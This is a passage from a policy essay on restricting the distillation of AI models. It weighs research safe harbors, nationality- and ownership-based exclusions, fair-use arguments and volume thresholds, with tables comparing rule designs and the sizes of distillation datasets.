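(400 × 0.80 + 600 × 0.60) ÷ 1,000 = 68 percent

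The auditor would publish a score 12 points too low without knowing about the error. If the test measured a dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in software, the model would look safer than it was. With an outright ban, the auditor would at least know to stop and appeal.

Developers can reasonably reply that material useful to auditors is often useful to distillers too, and that fraudsters can pose as researchers. Anthropic listed security research programs and educational accounts among the routes that fraudsters exploited most. A research exemption that relied only on an applicant's stated purpose would quickly attract the same fraudsters.

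Existing exemptions protect only some research. Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for approved security professionals, but that program concerns hacking and doesn't guarantee access to hidden reasoning. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a developer can still close the researcher's account or sue, and the policy doesn't clearly cover a study of political bias. H.R. 8283 has no research exemption.

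Before the current dispute, Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a broader proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked major developers to protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits and account suspensions. They considered the companies' own researcher access programs inadequate, partly because those programs lack independence. An outside body could decide who qualifies, so that a developer couldn't exclude a researcher who had embarrassed it.

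This proposal would protect people who evaluate models but not those who train new models on the answers, so Olmo's developers would need a second exemption. That exemption could, for example, allow a university to train on a fixed volume of outputs under its own name if it published its methods. Publishing the outputs too would help other researchers check the work, but would also give a Chinese company the same data for free. The exemption would therefore have to specify whether researchers could share their datasets or only their results.

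### Customers excluded by nationality or ownership

*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) describes the June order on Anthropic's most advanced models as applying to foreign nationals anywhere. Under those terms, a German doctoral student in Boston was in the same position as an engineer at Moonshot. Ownership rules are narrower, but they also exclude people because of a connection rather than anything they did.

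Few dispute that most of these people have never distilled a model. It is less clear whether rules based on conduct would protect developers equally well. Anthropic replies that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its employees want. Rules based on conduct also take effect late, when a distiller may already have collected what it wanted.

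This reply is fairly convincing for companies, since a parent company can instruct a subsidiary, but much less so for individuals. A nationality rule would exclude a Chinese accountant at a European bank who isn't training a model, but wouldn't stop a distiller from paying an American to open an account. It would also disrupt any American laboratory that employs foreign researchers.

Developers that exclude customers can weaken their own competitive position. Some of those customers switch to competitors' open models, and others buy from transfer stations, which helps finance the gray market.

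A developer could reduce the harm by letting excluded companies apply for access. A Singapore subsidiary with a Chinese parent might accept a usage limit, keep its account separate from the parent's network, and let an outside auditor inspect its logs. OpenAI already considers some Chinese-owned companies case by case. Reviewing companies individually costs more than a blanket ban, and the parent could still put pressure on the subsidiary, so individual review would suit low-volume customers better than large ones.

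### Developers that trained on other people's work

Johnson notes that American developers built their models largely by crawling the open internet, and critics say the developers took almost all of that material without consent or payment. This affects what kind of protection Congress can consistently offer, though it doesn't excuse the use of stolen payment cards to distill Claude.

In the New York Times' case against OpenAI, the Justice Department filed a brief arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use. Techdirt defended that position in September, despite its distrust of the department. If an AI company may learn from newspaper articles without a license, it is hard to justify a new right that would stop others from learning from the company's answers, which probably aren't copyrighted. A rule against fraudulent access avoids this inconsistency because it concerns how someone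 obtained the material, not whether they may learn from it.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson would go further. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, quotes Thompson's proposal for a law that would state explicitly that collecting data to train models is fair use, and would bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for US companies. In return for legal certainty about their own training data, developers would have to let others learn from their models.

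This bargain would settle the complaint about double standards and protect projects like Olmo, but it would do little for the writers whose work the developers used. It might also be hard to limit to Americans, because a US startup could legally distill Claude and release the result as an open-weight model that any Chinese company could download. Developers could respond by hiding more of their models' reasoning, since the law would restrict their contracts but not their technical defenses.

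### Rules with a narrower target

Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should first decide which problem they want to solve. If the problem is unauthorized access by foreign competitors, the government can help developers identify fraudulent accounts and share information. If the problem is the spread of harmful capabilities, he wants evidence that distillation causes it before the government adopts stronger measures. He opposes rules that would mainly protect AI companies' commercial interests, because such rules could concentrate AI in a few companies that already control vast computing power and user data.

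He suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would provide the same help. Some of his evidence for restraint is now weaker, because he relied on DeepSeek's small share of the traffic in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic has since reported far more. The case for a study is, if anything, stronger, because Anthropic now says that distillation can transfer dangerous abilities even when few of the exchanges concern them, and CAISI could check this independently.

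Several groups with different interests support rules on how companies obtain model outputs. The American Action Forum, a think tank, would distinguish legitimate distillation from obtaining proprietary capabilities without authorization. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which OpenAI and Google later signed, acknowledges that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. It asks for targeted legal and commercial measures rather than sweeping restrictions on distillation.

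But "unauthorized" can still be defined broadly. CNAS's definition covers getting around contractual controls as well as technical, geographic and identity checks, and relies on a link to a foreign adversary to stay narrow. Without that link, it would cover both a university that broke a clause in its contract and a company with thousands of fake accounts. The table compares four designs that Congress could apply regardless of nationality.

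| What triggers a penalty | Company with fake accounts | University that breaks the terms under its own name | Company that buys transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach of terms against training | Covered | Covered | Usually not covered |
| Fraud or evasion of a ban | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if the rule includes knowing buyers |
| Breach of terms, with a research safe harbor | Covered | Protected within the limits | Usually not covered |
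| Breach of terms above a set volume | Covered if large enough | Protected if small enough | Usually not covered |

A volume threshold would not easily protect academics, because the known cases don't sort neatly by size. The estimates for the three companies below use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Collection | Examples or exchanges | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
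| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million |
| DeepSeek, in Anthropic's February report | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion |
| Moonshot, in the same February report | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax, in the same February report | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

A threshold of 20 billion tokens would cover Moonshot and MiniMax and exempt an academic project the size of OpenThoughts3, but it would miss DeepSeek's campaign. A threshold low enough to cover that campaign would also cover a research project as large as OpenThoughts3 if the project used a closed model. OpenThoughts3 itself would be unaffected because its teacher was open-weight. The threshold would also have to apply to all of a company's accounts together, or the company could stay below it by opening more accounts.

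Congress could avoid this tradeoff by combining the designs. The government could punish fraud at any volume, which would cover DeepSeek's fake accounts. A breach of contract without fraud would bring public penalties only above the threshold, and a qualifying research project could exceed the threshold with approval. A small startup that trained on Claude's answers under its own name would still risk losing its account, but it wouldn't face government penalties.

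Such a law would protect developers less against an honest customer that stays just below the threshold and publishes a very good dataset. It would also need a separate rule for companies like SenseTime that buy transcripts. Requiring proof that the buyer knew of the fraud would protect researchers who download public data in good faith, but investigators would need the vendor's records to prove that the buyer knew, and many vendors may be in China.
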